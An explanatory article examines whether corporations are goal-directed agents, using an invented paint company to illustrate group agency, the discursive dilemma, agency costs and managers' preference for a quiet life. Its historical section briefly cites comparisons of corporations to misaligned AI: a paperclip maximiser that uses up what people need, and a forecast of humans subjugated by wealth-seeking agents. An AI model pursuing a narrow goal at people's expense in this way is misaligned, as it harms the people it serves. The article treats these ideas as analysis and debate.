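# Corporations as goal-directed agents: selection, influence and conflict with human interests

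## What a corporation is and why it is compared to an agent

A corporation is an organisation that the law treats as a person in its own right. It can own property, sign contracts and go to court under its own name, and it carries on when its founders leave or die. The broader term "firm" covers any organisation that produces and sells under common management, whether or not the law gives it a separate identity. Almost all large firms in market economies are corporations.

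Corporations make plans and change them when they stop working, which has led some economists, philosophers and AI researchers to describe corporations as agents with goals of their own. Some go further and compare the corporation to an artificial intelligence that people built and no longer fully control. Others think this is a confusion, because they see a corporation as a legal device and believe that only the people who use it have goals.

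### An example: Wharf Paints

Suppose Ruth, Imran and Olga want to make paint. They register a company, Wharf Paints, which issues 100 shares at £1,000 each. Ruth buys 40, Imran 35 and Olga 25, so the company starts with £100,000. It borrows £200,000 from a bank, rents a workshop beside a river, buys mixing machines, and hires a dozen workers and a manager called Tom.

Armour, Hansmann and colleagues (2017), in *Foundations of Corporate Law*, find the same five features in business corporations everywhere: legal personality, limited liability, transferable shares, management under a board, and ownership by investors. Wharf Paints has all five.

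Legal personality means that Wharf Paints, not Ruth, owns the mixers. The bank, the landlord, the workers and the customers each have a contract with the company, so none needs to deal with three separate shareholders. If Imran runs up gambling debts, his creditors can go after his shares, but they cannot seize a mixer or make the company hand over 35% of its cash. Ruth cannot withdraw her £40,000 whenever she likes. Lawyers call this protection "entity shielding", and it reassures the bank because the machines remain available to back its loan whatever happens in the shareholders' private lives. Other rules settle whose signature binds the company and how someone can sue it. Armour and colleagues regard "legal personality" as a convenient label for these rules and see no functional reason to infer further attributes of persons from it. So being a person in law does not settle whether Wharf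 Paints is an agent in any deeper sense.

Limited liability works in the other direction, protecting shareholders' personal assets from the company's creditors. If Wharf Paints fails owing the bank £200,000, and its assets fetch only £120,000, the bank loses £80,000. The shareholders lose the £100,000 they put in, but the bank cannot claim their houses. This makes it much safer to invest in a business without watching over it every day, and so to hold small stakes in many businesses at once. Corporations existed long before limited liability became standard, which happened in English company law in the mid-nineteenth century and in California only in 1931. The rule is easier to justify for some creditors than for others. The bank knew the terms and could charge more interest to cover the risk, but a trout farmer downstream whose fish die after a solvent spill never agreed to bear it. Armour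 and colleagues doubt that limited liability towards such victims is a necessary or even valuable part of the corporate form.

Olga can sell her 25 shares to a stranger without ending the company's lease, loan or supply contracts. Each share carries one vote and an equal part of any profit. The shareholders elect a board of directors, in this case Ruth, Imran and a retired accountant. The board hires Tom, approves the big decisions and checks on the results, while Tom proposes those decisions and carries them out. With three shareholders, these layers almost completely overlap. In a company with a million shareholders, some of whom buy and sell every minute, hardly any of the owners help run it.

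Scholars disagree about what it means to own a corporation. Some legal scholars hold that shareholders own only their shares, because no one can own a legal person. Langlois (2026), in *The Corporation as an Evolved Organizational Design*, defends the more familiar view that owning a company means having the final say over whatever the contracts leave open and having a claim on some of the income left over.

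Economists call Tom the "agent" of the shareholders, meaning their delegate, and they study the difficulty of getting him to serve their interests when his own interests differ (the principal-agent problem). The comparison between corporations and agents uses the word in a different sense, in which Wharf Paints itself would be the agent.

### What counts as a goal-directed agent

A goal-directed agent is a system that represents its surroundings and acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others, adjusting its actions when circumstances change. The definition does not require consciousness, and very different systems can meet it.

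A thermostat barely counts as an agent, if it counts as one at all. It switches on the boiler when the room temperature drops below 19 degrees, but it does not itself model how boilers heat rooms. If an electrician connects it to an air conditioner by mistake, it will keep chilling a cold room. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) grades systems by how they generate actions, how they represent the link between actions and outcomes, and how they adapt. It ranks the thermostat low, as a device that reacts to a measurement and whose only model is implicit in its design. According to *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026), most people would refuse to call a thermostat a true agent, because it cannot evaluate alternatives.

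A fox that raids bins is a much clearer case of a goal-directed agent, because it finds another way to get food when one method stops working. It remembers which street has rubbish out on Tuesdays, and when the council hands out locking bins, it tries the next street or goes back to hunting rabbits.

A chess program is harder to rank as an agent. It represents the board perfectly, works out the consequences of each move, and chooses moves that lead towards a win, whatever its opponent does. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses it to illustrate goal-directedness, because the program prefers winning to losing and this preference steers its behaviour. It plans much further ahead than a fox, but it can act only on the board and can do nothing about a failing power supply. Agency therefore probably can't be measured on a single scale, since a system can be very good at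 planning but able to plan about only a narrow range of things.

Where an observer draws the system's boundary also matters. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that nobody can say whether a thermostat is an agent without first choosing a frame of reference, which includes the thermostat's boundary and its goal. A thermostat together with the householder who keeps turning the dial looks far more like an agent than the thermostat alone. Wharf Paints presents the same difficulty. One observer may see three shareholders and a manager using some machinery to pursue their own ends, while another may see a single organisation made up of people, files, habits and equipment.

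### How the comparison developed

Stewart Kyd, who wrote the first English treatise on corporate law in the late eighteenth century, described a corporation as many individuals united into one body that can act, in several respects, as an individual. In his 2017 talk *Dude, you broke the Future!*, the science fiction writer Charles Stross read Kyd's definition to an audience of programmers and asked whether it sounded like a piece of software.

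Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, had already made the case more formally in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012). Kuipers argued that a corporation fits a standard AI textbook's definition of an agent, which is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A corporation keeps some of its knowledge in databases and memos, and most of it in the minds and skills of its staff. It reasons partly through set business processes and partly when an employee makes a proposal and colleagues check it against the company's priorities. To show that a large corporation is distinct from even its most powerful members, Kuipers pointed to Apple's dismissal of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which could not have happened if Jobs and Apple had been the same agent. This independence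 varies in degree, and Kuipers conceded that it is effectively absent in a tiny company, which would cover Wharf Paints in its first year.

Kuipers argued that corporations face Darwinian selection, so the survivors are those that accumulate and protect wealth. They use that wealth to try to influence how people vote and what the law requires. People could then end up subjugated though not extinct, like chickens and dairy cows. Kuipers did not think this future inevitable, and considered the risk of a takeover by intelligent robots very small. Kuipers wanted to get corporations to behave as responsible members of society, which is difficult because a corporation probably has no consciousness and so cannot feel shame or guilt.

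Stross's version was funnier and less hopeful. Stross dated the appearance of the "very old, very slow AI's we call corporations" to somewhere between 1553 and 1844, when Britain began to let people register a company for a fee, without a royal charter or an act of Parliament. Stross compared companies to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment from debates about AI in which a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up everything people need. Car makers, brewers and insurers have different overt goals, Stross argued, but they share the implicit goal of bringing in revenue, because a company without revenue goes bust or is taken over by a bigger one. They usually earn the money by doing what they claim to do, but sometimes they manipulate their environment so that money flows to them anyway. Stross admitted that real companies are less single-minded than the machine, since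 they also expand into new markets and humour whoever is in charge.

Other writers adopted the phrase. Boing Boing's *LLCs are slow AIs* (2017) noted that the writer Ted Chiang held a similar view. In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (2023), the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly used the phrase to argue that AI built by corporations will inherit those corporations' objectives.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, examined the boldest version of the argument, which holds that corporations are already misaligned superintelligences because they outperform individual people at many mental tasks and have goals that differ from humanity's. Miles noticed that people who accept this draw incompatible conclusions from it. Some want to restrict or abolish corporations. Some point out that living standards have risen enormously in the age of corporations, and conclude that superintelligent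 AI is nothing to fear. Others hope that the methods used to control corporations will also work on AI.

Miles concluded that a corporation is more or less an agent, though its stated goals may not be its actual ones, and that it has the general intelligence of the people in it. Whether it is superintelligent depends on the task. SpaceX can design a better rocket than any one engineer could, but a company playing a strategy game would do about as well as the best player it could hire. Corporations are also slow to react, which Miles thought was a big part of why governments can control them. Miles left misalignment for a separate video.

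Philosophers and lawyers have drawn the same parallel, with less focus on catastrophe. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, treats an organised group that has beliefs, goals and the capacity to act on them as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on social hardware instead of electronics. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes the idea of collective agency as well established but less secure than that of individual agency. *How to Count AIs* (2026) makes the comparison in the other direction, proposing a legal form for AI agents, the "A-corp", modelled on the corporation.

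The opposition has a long history too. Langlois traces it to the economist Milton Friedman, who argued in 1970 that only people can have goals, and to Michael Jensen and William Meckling, who in 1976 described the firm as a legal fiction that serves as a meeting point for contracts. Watson (2026), in *Reining in Big Tech Corporations*, rejects the contractual view and calls corporations artificial entities that states create and empower. However, something that a state creates need not have aims of its own. When Stross compared corporations to alien invaders in 2010, in an earlier version of the idea, the economist Paul Krugman objected that the culprits in the financial crisis were greedy individuals who had exploited the corporate form to enrich themselves, often wrecking their own corporations in the process (reprinted in Futurismic's *Aliens among us*, 2010).

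### Four separate claims

Much of this disagreement comes from treating several claims as one. Kuipers and Stross both rely on four:

1. Firms have goals of their own, over and above the goals of the people in them.
2. Competition makes firms adaptive, so that over time an industry fills up with firms that suit their market.
3. Firms reshape the conditions they compete under, for example by influencing laws.
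4. The goals that firms pursue, whoever's goals they really are, can conflict with human interests.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. If ten paint companies each keep to their founder's recipe and never learn anything, but customers prefer paint that lasts, the companies with good recipes will grow and the others will close. After twenty years, the industry will make much better paint. Competition would produce this improvement even if Friedman was right that only people have goals. Conversely, a company with a permanent monopoly on paint might hold to its founding purpose through five generations of staff.

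Or suppose that Ruth persuades the town council to require an expensive licence for making paint, which keeps newcomers out. This changes the conditions under which Wharf Paints competes, but the goal may have been Ruth's alone, much as Krugman would expect. The licence need not harm the town. If it also prevents the sale of lead paint, it protects residents as well as the company.

The claim that corporations conflict with human interests requires even fewer assumptions. If Tom saves £5,000 a year by tipping used solvent into the river, the trout farmer bears the same loss whether the goal was the company's, its shareholders' or Tom's own, because he wanted a bonus. A monopolist could do the same damage without any pressure from competitors. A corporation could also have goals of its own that harm nobody, such as keeping a lighthouse lit. The trout farmer's complaint depends only on the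 claim about conflicting interests, which is one of the four claims that must all be true for Kuipers's forecast of subjugation to hold.

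## Whether a corporation has goals of its own

When Ruth tells the bank that Wharf Paints wants to break into marine paint, she may be describing the company, or she may be using shorthand for what she and a few colleagues want. Anyone who thinks she could be describing the company has to explain what would make her statement true. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed one of the fullest explanations during the 2000s.

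### The conditions for agency

According to List, an agent needs beliefs, goals and the capacity to act on them. In this account, a belief is any state that represents how things are, and a goal is any state that encodes how the agent would like them to be. Philosophers call a system with all three features an "intentional agent". For example, a person who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen goes to the kitchen.

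The definition does not require a brain. Wharf Paints' stock system currently shows 90 litres of blue pigment, and its board has approved a target of 2,000 tins a month. When the pigment runs low, a clerk orders more. If the supplier goes out of business, someone at the company finds another. The company keeps receiving pigment and shipping paint, even though nobody there needs to know the stock level, the target and the supplier's terms all at once.

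Most groups don't meet these conditions. List excludes pedestrians on a street, workers on strike and villagers cooperating on a shared project, because the agency stays with the individuals even when they act together. Disagreement does not disqualify a group, however. Ruth and Imran can fight for years over where the company should go, and it still counts as an agent so long as an observer needs to treat it as one to explain what it does.

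The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test for agency that an outsider could use. To take the "intentional stance" towards something is to treat it as if it had beliefs and goals, and to use them to predict what it will do. If this produces many useful predictions, the thing counts as an agent. A volcano fails the test because attributing beliefs and goals to it does not help predict its eruptions. If Wharf Paints wants to keep its largest customer and believes that the customer is shopping around, a rival who knows this can predict that the company will match a discount, without knowing who sits on the board.

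For Dennett, being an agent just means passing this test. List thinks that passing is only good evidence of agency, and that the company must actually have the right internal states. List argues that some companies do have them. Social scientists cannot make sense of how firms and states behave without treating them as agents, which List takes as a provisional reason to think they really are agents. People believe in gravity and electromagnetic fields for the same reason, because explanations cannot do without them. List adds that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's model of a rational, self-interested agent better than any human being does.

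The argument that corporations have goals of their own depends heavily on whether social scientists need to describe them that way. A model can be useful without being indispensable. Economists, for example, treat consumers as perfect calculators, though few economists believe they are. The argument is stronger if something inside a company makes its views differ from those of its members.

### Whose decision it is

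Peter French, whose work from the late 1970s onwards started much of the modern debate, looked for a corporation's own goals in its "corporate internal decision structure". This structure sets out who holds which post and who answers to whom, and includes rules for recognising which decisions count as the company's. If someone buys his brother a van on the company's account, he has broken those rules, and the purchase is his own act. If the board votes to buy a delivery van because it fits the company's policy of delivering within a day, the vote counts as the company's decision. The company's reason is faster delivery, even though one director may have voted for the van because he wanted his lunch.

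Critics replied that the official chart often fails to describe how a company makes its decisions. The deeper problem is that even a perfect chart would not show that the company has intentions of its own. The rules of chess determine which hand movements count as checkmate, but nobody concludes that the game has intentions. French's structure explains how to tell the company's acts from Tom's, but it does not rule out that the policy behind those acts is simply what Ruth and Imran want.

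French hoped to show that companies can be morally responsible, which takes more than agency. A fox has goals, but people don't hold it morally responsible for what it does. For List, a responsible agent must be able to judge right from wrong and respond to that judgement, have the relevant information, and control its choice. List argues that some corporations may qualify because they have procedures, such as ethics committees, through which outsiders can challenge them with reasons. The question matters in cases like that of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, yet the courts found nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. But List warns against inferring that a company is responsible merely because no person is, since by that reasoning people could blame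 a hurricane. Whether corporations are conscious is a separate question, since agency does not require consciousness.

### A board that contradicts itself

List and Pettit's best evidence that a group can have views of its own is a voting puzzle that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed in courts. A panel of judges can find by majority that each condition for liability holds, yet also find by majority that the defendant is not liable. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) argued that any group that avows purposes will face the same problem, and called the general version the "discursive dilemma".

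Suppose that the board of Wharf Paints is deciding whether to spend £80,000 on equipment for making marine paint. Ruth, Imran and Joan, the retired accountant, all agree that the company should invest if two things are true, and otherwise should not:

- P: boatyards will keep buying marine paint for at least five years.
- Q: the company can make it safely in the present workshop.

They vote as follows.

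| | P: demand will last | Q: the workshop is safe | Invest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Imran | Yes | No | No |
| Joan | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but if the board adopts the majority's answer to every question, it will hold that demand will last, that the workshop is safe, that these two facts are enough to justify investing, and that it should not invest.

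Suppose the board wants a different voting rule, one that gives each director equal weight, treats every question alike, and always produces a complete and consistent set of answers. With equal weights, only the number of supporters matters. P and Q have two supporters each. If two are enough, the board accepts both. But two directors also believe that P and Q are not both true, so the board must accept that as well, and it contradicts itself. If two are not enough, the board rejects P and must accept that P is false, which only Joan believes. One supporter is then enough, so the board must also accept that P and Q are both true, which only Ruth believes. This contradicts its rejection of P. No rule of this kind can work for these votes, and List and Pettit proved a more general version of this result in 2002.

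The majority's answers cannot all be true, so any full and consistent set of answers must overrule the majority on at least one question. The board could vote only on P and Q and let the answers decide the investment. Wharf Paints would then buy the equipment, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. The board could instead vote only on the investment and turn it down. To stay consistent, it would then have to deny either that demand will last or that the workshop is safe, and a majority believes each of those things. Letting Ruth decide everything would restore consistency, but the company's views would then simply be hers. Requiring unanimity would also prevent contradictions, but in this case the board would have no view about demand or the workshop.

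A group that made one decision and then disbanded could ignore this, but a company would find that harder. In March the bank asks whether demand for marine paint will last, and the board agrees that it will. In May the insurer asks about the workshop, and the board agrees that it is safe. When the investment comes up in July, Imran and Joan vote against it for different reasons, and the bank asks why the company is ignoring its own conclusions. The board could accurately reply that two directors disagreed with different parts, but a borrower needs to give its bank a better answer than that. Pettit argues that groups with purposes must therefore impose reason on the group as a whole rather than rely on each member being reasonable. He calls groups that do so "social integrates" and thinks that they have minds of their own.

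A group can even hold a view that none of its members shares, as List points out. Suppose investing also depends on a third condition, R, that the bank will lend the money cheaply. Ruth accepts P and Q but not R, Imran accepts P and R but not Q, and Joan accepts Q and R but not P. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so a board that votes on the conditions will invest, although every director thinks that investing is a mistake.

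Anyone who knew how each director voted on each condition, and which procedure the board used, could still work out what the company would conclude. But the company's view on investing depends on the directors' views about demand, safety and credit, and not simply on their views about investing. This gives the company "a mind of its own" only in a modest sense, but it is enough to show that "Wharf Paints believes the investment is sound" cannot always be shorthand for "most of the directors believe it".

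Real boards may often escape the dilemma. They can vote on the investment without recording their reasons. Or Imran, anticipating the outcome, can vote against P as well as Q, and the purchase will fail without any contradiction. The dilemma shows what a company must do to stay consistent, but not how often companies do it.

It also applies more to beliefs than to goals. The directors disagreed about boatyards and ventilation, but they all wanted a profitable investment. Goals can produce a similar puzzle. Suppose Ruth ranks marine paint first, house paint second and car paint third, Imran ranks them house, car, marine, and Joan ranks them car, marine, house. Majorities then prefer marine to house, house to car, and car to marine. The company needs a procedure to reach a stable ranking, and most directors may dislike part of that ranking. But the procedure still selects from aims that the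 directors brought with them. The case for corporate beliefs is therefore stronger than the case for corporate goals, at least in a young company whose founders still run it.

### The firm as a meeting point for contracts

The opposing view has been very influential in economics. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) described the firm as a legal fiction, a "nexus" of contracts among individuals, and applied the same description to universities, hospitals, cities and even the federal government. The individuals' objectives often conflict, and what people call the firm's behaviour is the result of the contracts bringing those objectives into some sort of balance. "The firm is not an individual," they wrote, and its behaviour is like that of a market. Few people treat the wheat market as a person with intentions, and Jensen and Meckling thought it equally mistaken to treat a firm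 as one.

Suppose the price of pigment rises and Wharf Paints adds 50p to the price of a tin. Ruth wants her dividend, Tom wants his bonus, and the bank's loan requires profits to stay above a certain level. What each of them wants and what their contracts allow explain the increase. Adding that the company wanted to protect its profits seems to explain nothing more.

Treating a firm as a person can also hide who pays for what it does. If Wharf Paints "gives" £10,000 to repair a playground, the money has to come from someone, whether through lower dividends, lower wages or higher paint prices. Jensen and Meckling thought it seriously misleading to ask whether a firm has a social responsibility, or what its objective should be, because such questions treat the firm as a person. Treating it as a single maximiser also leaves unexplained how people with conflicting aims would produce maximum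 profit. They complained that the economist's "theory of the firm" was a theory of markets in which the firm was a black box. This complaint bears directly on List's argument, which uses that theory as part of its evidence that social scientists need to treat firms as agents. Jensen and Meckling proposed to treat the people inside the firm as the maximisers instead, so that they could study the costs that arise when a manager's interests differ from the owners'.

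Jensen and Meckling doubted that a firm has an inside, and saw little point in counting some of the people who have contracts with it as part of the firm and others not. Workers, lenders, suppliers and customers all have such contracts. A customer's contract can continue even after the sale, since someone who buys a tin of paint may have a right to a refund if the paint peels. If a firm has no boundary, it is hard to say what the agent is supposed to be.

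The discursive dilemma doesn't refute this view. A voting procedure is one more arrangement that people have agreed to, and such arrangements often have results that nobody wanted. Drivers cause traffic jams that none of them wants, yet a jam has no goals. So a company isn't an agent just because its board buys equipment that every director opposes. List and Pettit also need the point that a company, unlike a traffic jam, can notice when its commitments clash and respond. For example, the board can reopen the question of demand or change its investment policy.

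Jensen and Meckling called the firm a legal fiction, by which they meant an artificial construct that lets the law treat an organisation as an individual. That label does not settle whether a corporation has goals of its own, because artificial constructs can have real effects. Banknotes, for example, owe their value to one, and people can still pay rent with them. Jensen and Meckling also conceded that their definition of the firm had little substantive content, and valued it mainly for the questions it raises, such as why people choose one set of contracts over another.

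Pettit's *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* answers the claim that group agents are fictions by asking what evidence could show that something is an agent. The evidence could come from how it deals with its physical surroundings, as when a fox gets round a locked bin, or from how it deals with other agents. Pettit argues that in practice only a group's dealings with other agents can show that it is one. The groups that people recognise as agents can all make contracts and commitments, as individuals can, and Pettit concludes that they are agents in their own right and not fronts for individuals.

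Pettit (2023) breaks group agency into five elements: flexibility in pursuing a purpose, the acquiescence of individual members, authorising a voice, constructing a voice, and a capacity for commitment. At Wharf Paints, the workers and shareholders go along with the board's decisions even when they would have chosen differently. Tom has the authority to speak for the company to its customers. The board must make sure that what Tom promises in June is consistent with what Ruth told the bank in March, which the discursive dilemma makes difficult. If all goes well, a boatyard can rely on the company's promise to deliver 500 tins in October even if Tom has left by then.

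This is a good reply to the comparison with the wheat market, since nobody can ask the wheat market to explain last week's prices or hold it to a promise about next week's. It also raises a problem for the idea of a firm as a set of contracts among individuals, because the bank's contract is with Wharf Paints rather than with any individual. Jensen and Meckling can answer that the law merely treats the company as a party, and that the tins arrive because particular people expect to be paid for making and delivering them. That is probably true, but a person also keeps promises through the workings of many neurons, and that does not make the person a fiction. The comparison is imperfect because a clerk, unlike a neuron, may abandon the company's purposes for a better job. When enough people do that, predictions about what "the company" will do fail.

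The right level of explanation therefore depends on the question. A boatyard that wants to know whether its paint will arrive can usually ignore the clerk's ambitions, but a shareholder who wants to know why Tom's company car is so expensive needs to consider Tom's.

### Hard cases

A crowd is the easiest case, because Jensen and Meckling would explain its movements by the aims of the people in it, and so would List and Pettit. When a theatre catches fire, everyone heads for the exits, and if one is blocked they turn towards another. The crowd adjusts only because each person wants to get out and can see where the others are going. It has no records, no policy and nobody who can speak for it.

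The crowd could turn itself into an agent, perhaps by forming a committee to sue the theatre, but explaining how is surprisingly hard. Pettit holds that individuals become a group agent by undertaking to reason as a group. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, finds this puzzling, because it is hard to see how they could take that step collectively unless they were already an agent. Company founders seem to avoid this problem. Ruth, Imran and Olga could each decide, as individuals, to sign a document that sets up a board and says how it will vote. They would need to cooperate, but this kind of cooperation does not require a group agent.

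Markets are a harder case for Dennett than for List. Traders describe markets as nervous or hopeful, and say that a market "wants" lower interest rates. If such descriptions predicted the market's behavior well enough, it would seem to count as an agent under Dennett's test. List could still deny this by arguing that nothing in the market encodes a goal that guides its behavior. Thousands of traders have goals, and prices result from their trades. By the same reasoning, a predictable firm might not be an agent if all its apparent goals were by-products of interactions among people pursuing their own goals.

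Suppose Imran registers a company whose only purpose is to own his flat. It has no staff and no office, but it is as much a legal person as Wharf Paints. Imran makes every decision, so predicting what the company will do means finding out what he wants. Jensen and Meckling's description fits this company almost perfectly. The example also shows that the legal power to make contracts is not enough for group agency, since there is no group here whose views need reconciling. A group can also have agency without being a legal person. An unregistered sailing club, for example, may have a committee, a budget and a firm policy on who may use the boats.

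A firm run by one owner falls somewhere in between. If Ruth buys out the others and becomes the sole director, the discursive dilemma can no longer arise in the boardroom, because no one else votes. The goals of Wharf Paints are then hers, and she can change them whenever she likes. But if the firm has grown to 200 staff, it still knows many things Ruth does not, such as which primer blisters in salt water and which boatyard pays late. It could meet List's conditions for agency while getting its goals from one person. "Wharf Paints wants to sell more marine paint" would then be shorthand for what Ruth wants, even if "Wharf Paints knows how to make it" is not shorthand for what she knows.

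The hardest case for the shorthand view is a firm whose entire staff has changed. Suppose that after forty years Ruth, Imran, Olga, Joan and Tom have all left Wharf Paints, and strangers own the shares. The company still specialises in marine paint and still honours guarantees that none of its present employees signed. Its goal cannot be shorthand for what the founders want, because they have died or lost interest. Jensen and Meckling could say that it is shorthand for what the present staff and owners want, since each of them joined for their own reasons and accepted the contracts on offer. That will often be right, but it is less convincing if most of the present directors would privately prefer to make something else, and keep to marine paint because the company's policy and loan agreements commit it to that.

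Even then, the company may only have a habit. The difference would show in how it responds when the old way of selling paint stops working. If the boatyards close and the sales office keeps posting catalogues to them, the company is only following a habit. If the staff see that the sales target is out of reach, find ferry operators who need the same paint, and persuade the board to change the recipe for them, the company is behaving much more like an agent with a goal, regardless of who first gave it that goal.

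## What firms pursue: profit, managers' interests and written missions

A boatyard owner who asks what Wharf Paints is trying to achieve could get four different answers. The company's founding document says its purpose is to make durable paint for boats and buildings. British law requires its directors to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders, while considering workers, customers, the community and the environment. Tom's bonus depends on how many tins he sells. The company's record suggests another aim, because for ten years it has turned down every order that would have meant running a night shift.

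The purpose clause in a firm's founding document is the weakest guide to what the firm pursues, since lawyers usually draft it broadly enough to permit almost anything. The board's legal duty is also loose, because courts rarely second-guess an ordinary business decision made in good faith. A bonus tied to sales gives a manager a reason to push sales, but the board can overrule the manager.

Behaviour is a better guide to a company's goals than its written mission, since an agent's goals should show up in what it does. But the same behaviour can fit several goals. A company might refuse orders that require a night shift because the overtime would cost more than the orders would earn, or because its manager likes to be home by six. If overtime became much cheaper and the company still refused the orders, the second explanation would look more likely.

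### Profit, share price and shareholder welfare

Even people who agree that a company should serve its shareholders can disagree about whether it should pursue this year's profit or a higher share price. Suppose a manager at a paint company stops testing its marine primer, which saves £30,000 and raises this year's profit. The share price depends on what investors expect the company to earn in future, so it will fall if they learn that testing has stopped and expect boatyards to leave when the primer blisters. If they don't learn about it, the price may rise along with the profit. A manager whose pay depends on the share price therefore has a reason to care about what investors believe as well as what is true.

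Shareholders' welfare differs from both because it includes things other than money. Milton Friedman's 1970 essay *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* is the best-known argument for ignoring this difference. Friedman held that a manager is the owners' employee and should do what they want, which is generally to make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. He argued that a manager who spends the company's money on good causes is in effect taxing the owners and deciding how to use the proceeds. Profit matters in this argument because the owners want it, and Friedman allowed that the manager of a corporation set up for another purpose, such as running a hospital, should pursue that purpose instead.

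Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales accepted that starting point in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), but denied that it means companies should always maximize profit. Friedman's advice works well for the playground. If Wharf Paints pays out £10,000 instead of donating it, the shareholders can donate the money themselves and the playground is no worse off. But suppose the company could save £5,000 a year by legally tipping its solvent into the river, and repairing the damage would cost £40,000 a year. The extra dividends wouldn't cover the repairs. If keeping the river clean is worth more than £5,000 a year to the shareholders in total, they are better off if the company gives up the saving.

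Hart and Zingales argued that this happens whenever a company can prevent harm more cheaply than its shareholders can repair it, and the law does not already deal with the harm. They proposed letting shareholders vote on broad policies, because managers cannot simply guess what shareholders value. Shareholders will disagree, and their votes can produce the same cycles as a board's. It is also unclear how much weight to give people who hold shares for only a few hours.

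A takeover can raise a firm's share price while leaving its shareholders worse off. Suppose Wharf Paints has a million small shareholders, most of whom want a clean river, and a bidder who plans to dump the firm's solvent in it offers slightly more than the current share price. Each shareholder knows that their own sale won't decide what happens to the river, so they all sell, and the river gets dirtier. Hart and Zingales called this "amoral drift". The threat of takeover may therefore keep managers focused on the share price without making them pursue everything shareholders want.

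### What a manager's comforts cost

This assumes that managers try to serve shareholders. Jensen and Meckling, who described the firm as a nexus of contracts, explained in the same 1976 paper why managers often don't. A manager who owns 10% of the shares bears only 10 cents of each dollar the company spends on perks.

Suppose Ruth had founded Wharf Paints alone, and the company is worth £1 million before it spends anything on her comfort. She is thinking of selling 90% of it and staying on as manager. There are four things she might like the company to buy.

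| Perk | Cost to the company | Worth to Ruth | Her share of the cost if she owns 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refurbished office | £20,000 | £30,000 | £2,000 |
| Sports car | £40,000 | £24,000 | £4,000 |
| Trade fairs in Monaco | £50,000 | £10,000 | £5,000 |
| Fountain in the lobby | £30,000 | £2,000 | £3,000 |

As sole owner, Ruth pays the full cost of everything and buys only the office. With 10% of the shares, she buys the office, the car and the trips, but not the fountain, which would still cost her more than it is worth to her.

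The new investors pay for this only if they fail to foresee it. If they expected Ruth to buy only the office, they would value the company at £980,000 and pay £882,000 for their 90%. She would then spend another £90,000, and their stake would be worth £801,000. Investors who foresee this will offer £801,000 from the start, so Ruth bears the loss. She spends £90,000 on a car and trips that are worth £34,000 to her, which leaves her £56,000 worse off than if she could have credibly promised to buy only the office.

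Ruth therefore has a reason to invite supervision. If an auditor who charges £15,000 can stop the trips but not the car, the total loss falls to £31,000, which is the auditor's fee plus the £16,000 she wastes on the car. Jensen and Meckling used the term "agency costs" for the sum of what owners spend on monitoring, what managers spend on guaranteeing their own good conduct, and the loss that remains. Ruth may still want to sell, because spreading her savings over several investments could easily be worth £31,000 to her.

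Tom owns no shares, so perks cost him nothing directly. Only his bonus and the fear of dismissal restrain him. Managers of large companies are usually more like Tom than Ruth. *Enjoying the Quiet Life* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) cites a representative sample of large American public companies in which 90% of chief executives owned less than 5% of their company's shares.

Giving managers more shares is the obvious remedy, but it can make them too cautious. *Playing It Safe* (2014) points out that a manager with most of his wealth in one company has more to lose if a risky project fails, and so may avoid projects that shareholders with many investments would welcome. Jensen and Meckling suspected that lack of effort was a bigger problem than perks. Managers with small stakes would put less effort into finding profitable new ventures, they thought, because learning about a new technology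 is hard work, and an auditor would find this much harder to spot than spending on perks.

### Do managers want a quiet life?

Economists had long disagreed about what managers would do if nobody watched them closely. A popular theory was that they would expand their companies, since running a bigger one brings more prestige. John Hicks suggested in 1935 that the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested these ideas using a change in American law that made hostile takeovers harder.

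In a hostile takeover, a bidder buys control from the shareholders against the managers' wishes, and often replaces the managers. Bidders in the 1980s tended to borrow heavily and repay the loans by selling some of the target's assets. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 states gave managers something close to a veto over these takeovers by passing "business combination" laws. Unless the target's board had agreed in advance, a bidder had to wait three to five years before selling assets or merging with the target.

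Simply comparing companies before and after these laws would be misleading, because a recession might have arrived at the same time. But a state's law covers the companies incorporated there, wherever their factories are. Take two factories in New York, one owned by a company incorporated in Delaware and the other by a company incorporated in California. Both face the same local economy, but only the first gained protection when Delaware passed its law in 1988. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimated the effect of a law as

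(change in protected factories) − (change in unprotected factories).

They applied this to census records of American factories from 1976 to 1995, with about 224,000 yearly observations, and used a separate survey for head offices.

| Outcome | Average | Change after a law |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers' hourly pay | $7.60 | up 1.3% |
| Pay in head offices and similar sites | | up about 4% |
| Chance that a company closes or sells a given plant in a year | 9% | down 2.5 points |
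| Share of plants newly built or bought in a year | 6.5% | down 1.9 points |
| Productivity rank within the industry | | down 1.3 percentiles |
| Return on capital | 21% | down 0.8 points |

Apart from hiring more head-office staff, the companies did not grow, which is evidence against empire-building. The higher wages did not pay for themselves through better work, since productivity fell, and fell furthest two or more years after a law passed. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the average manager prefers to avoid difficult decisions. Generous pay helps managers avoid conflict with workers. Closing an old plant means layoffs and perhaps a fight with a union, while opening a new one means finding a project and learning an unfamiliar business.

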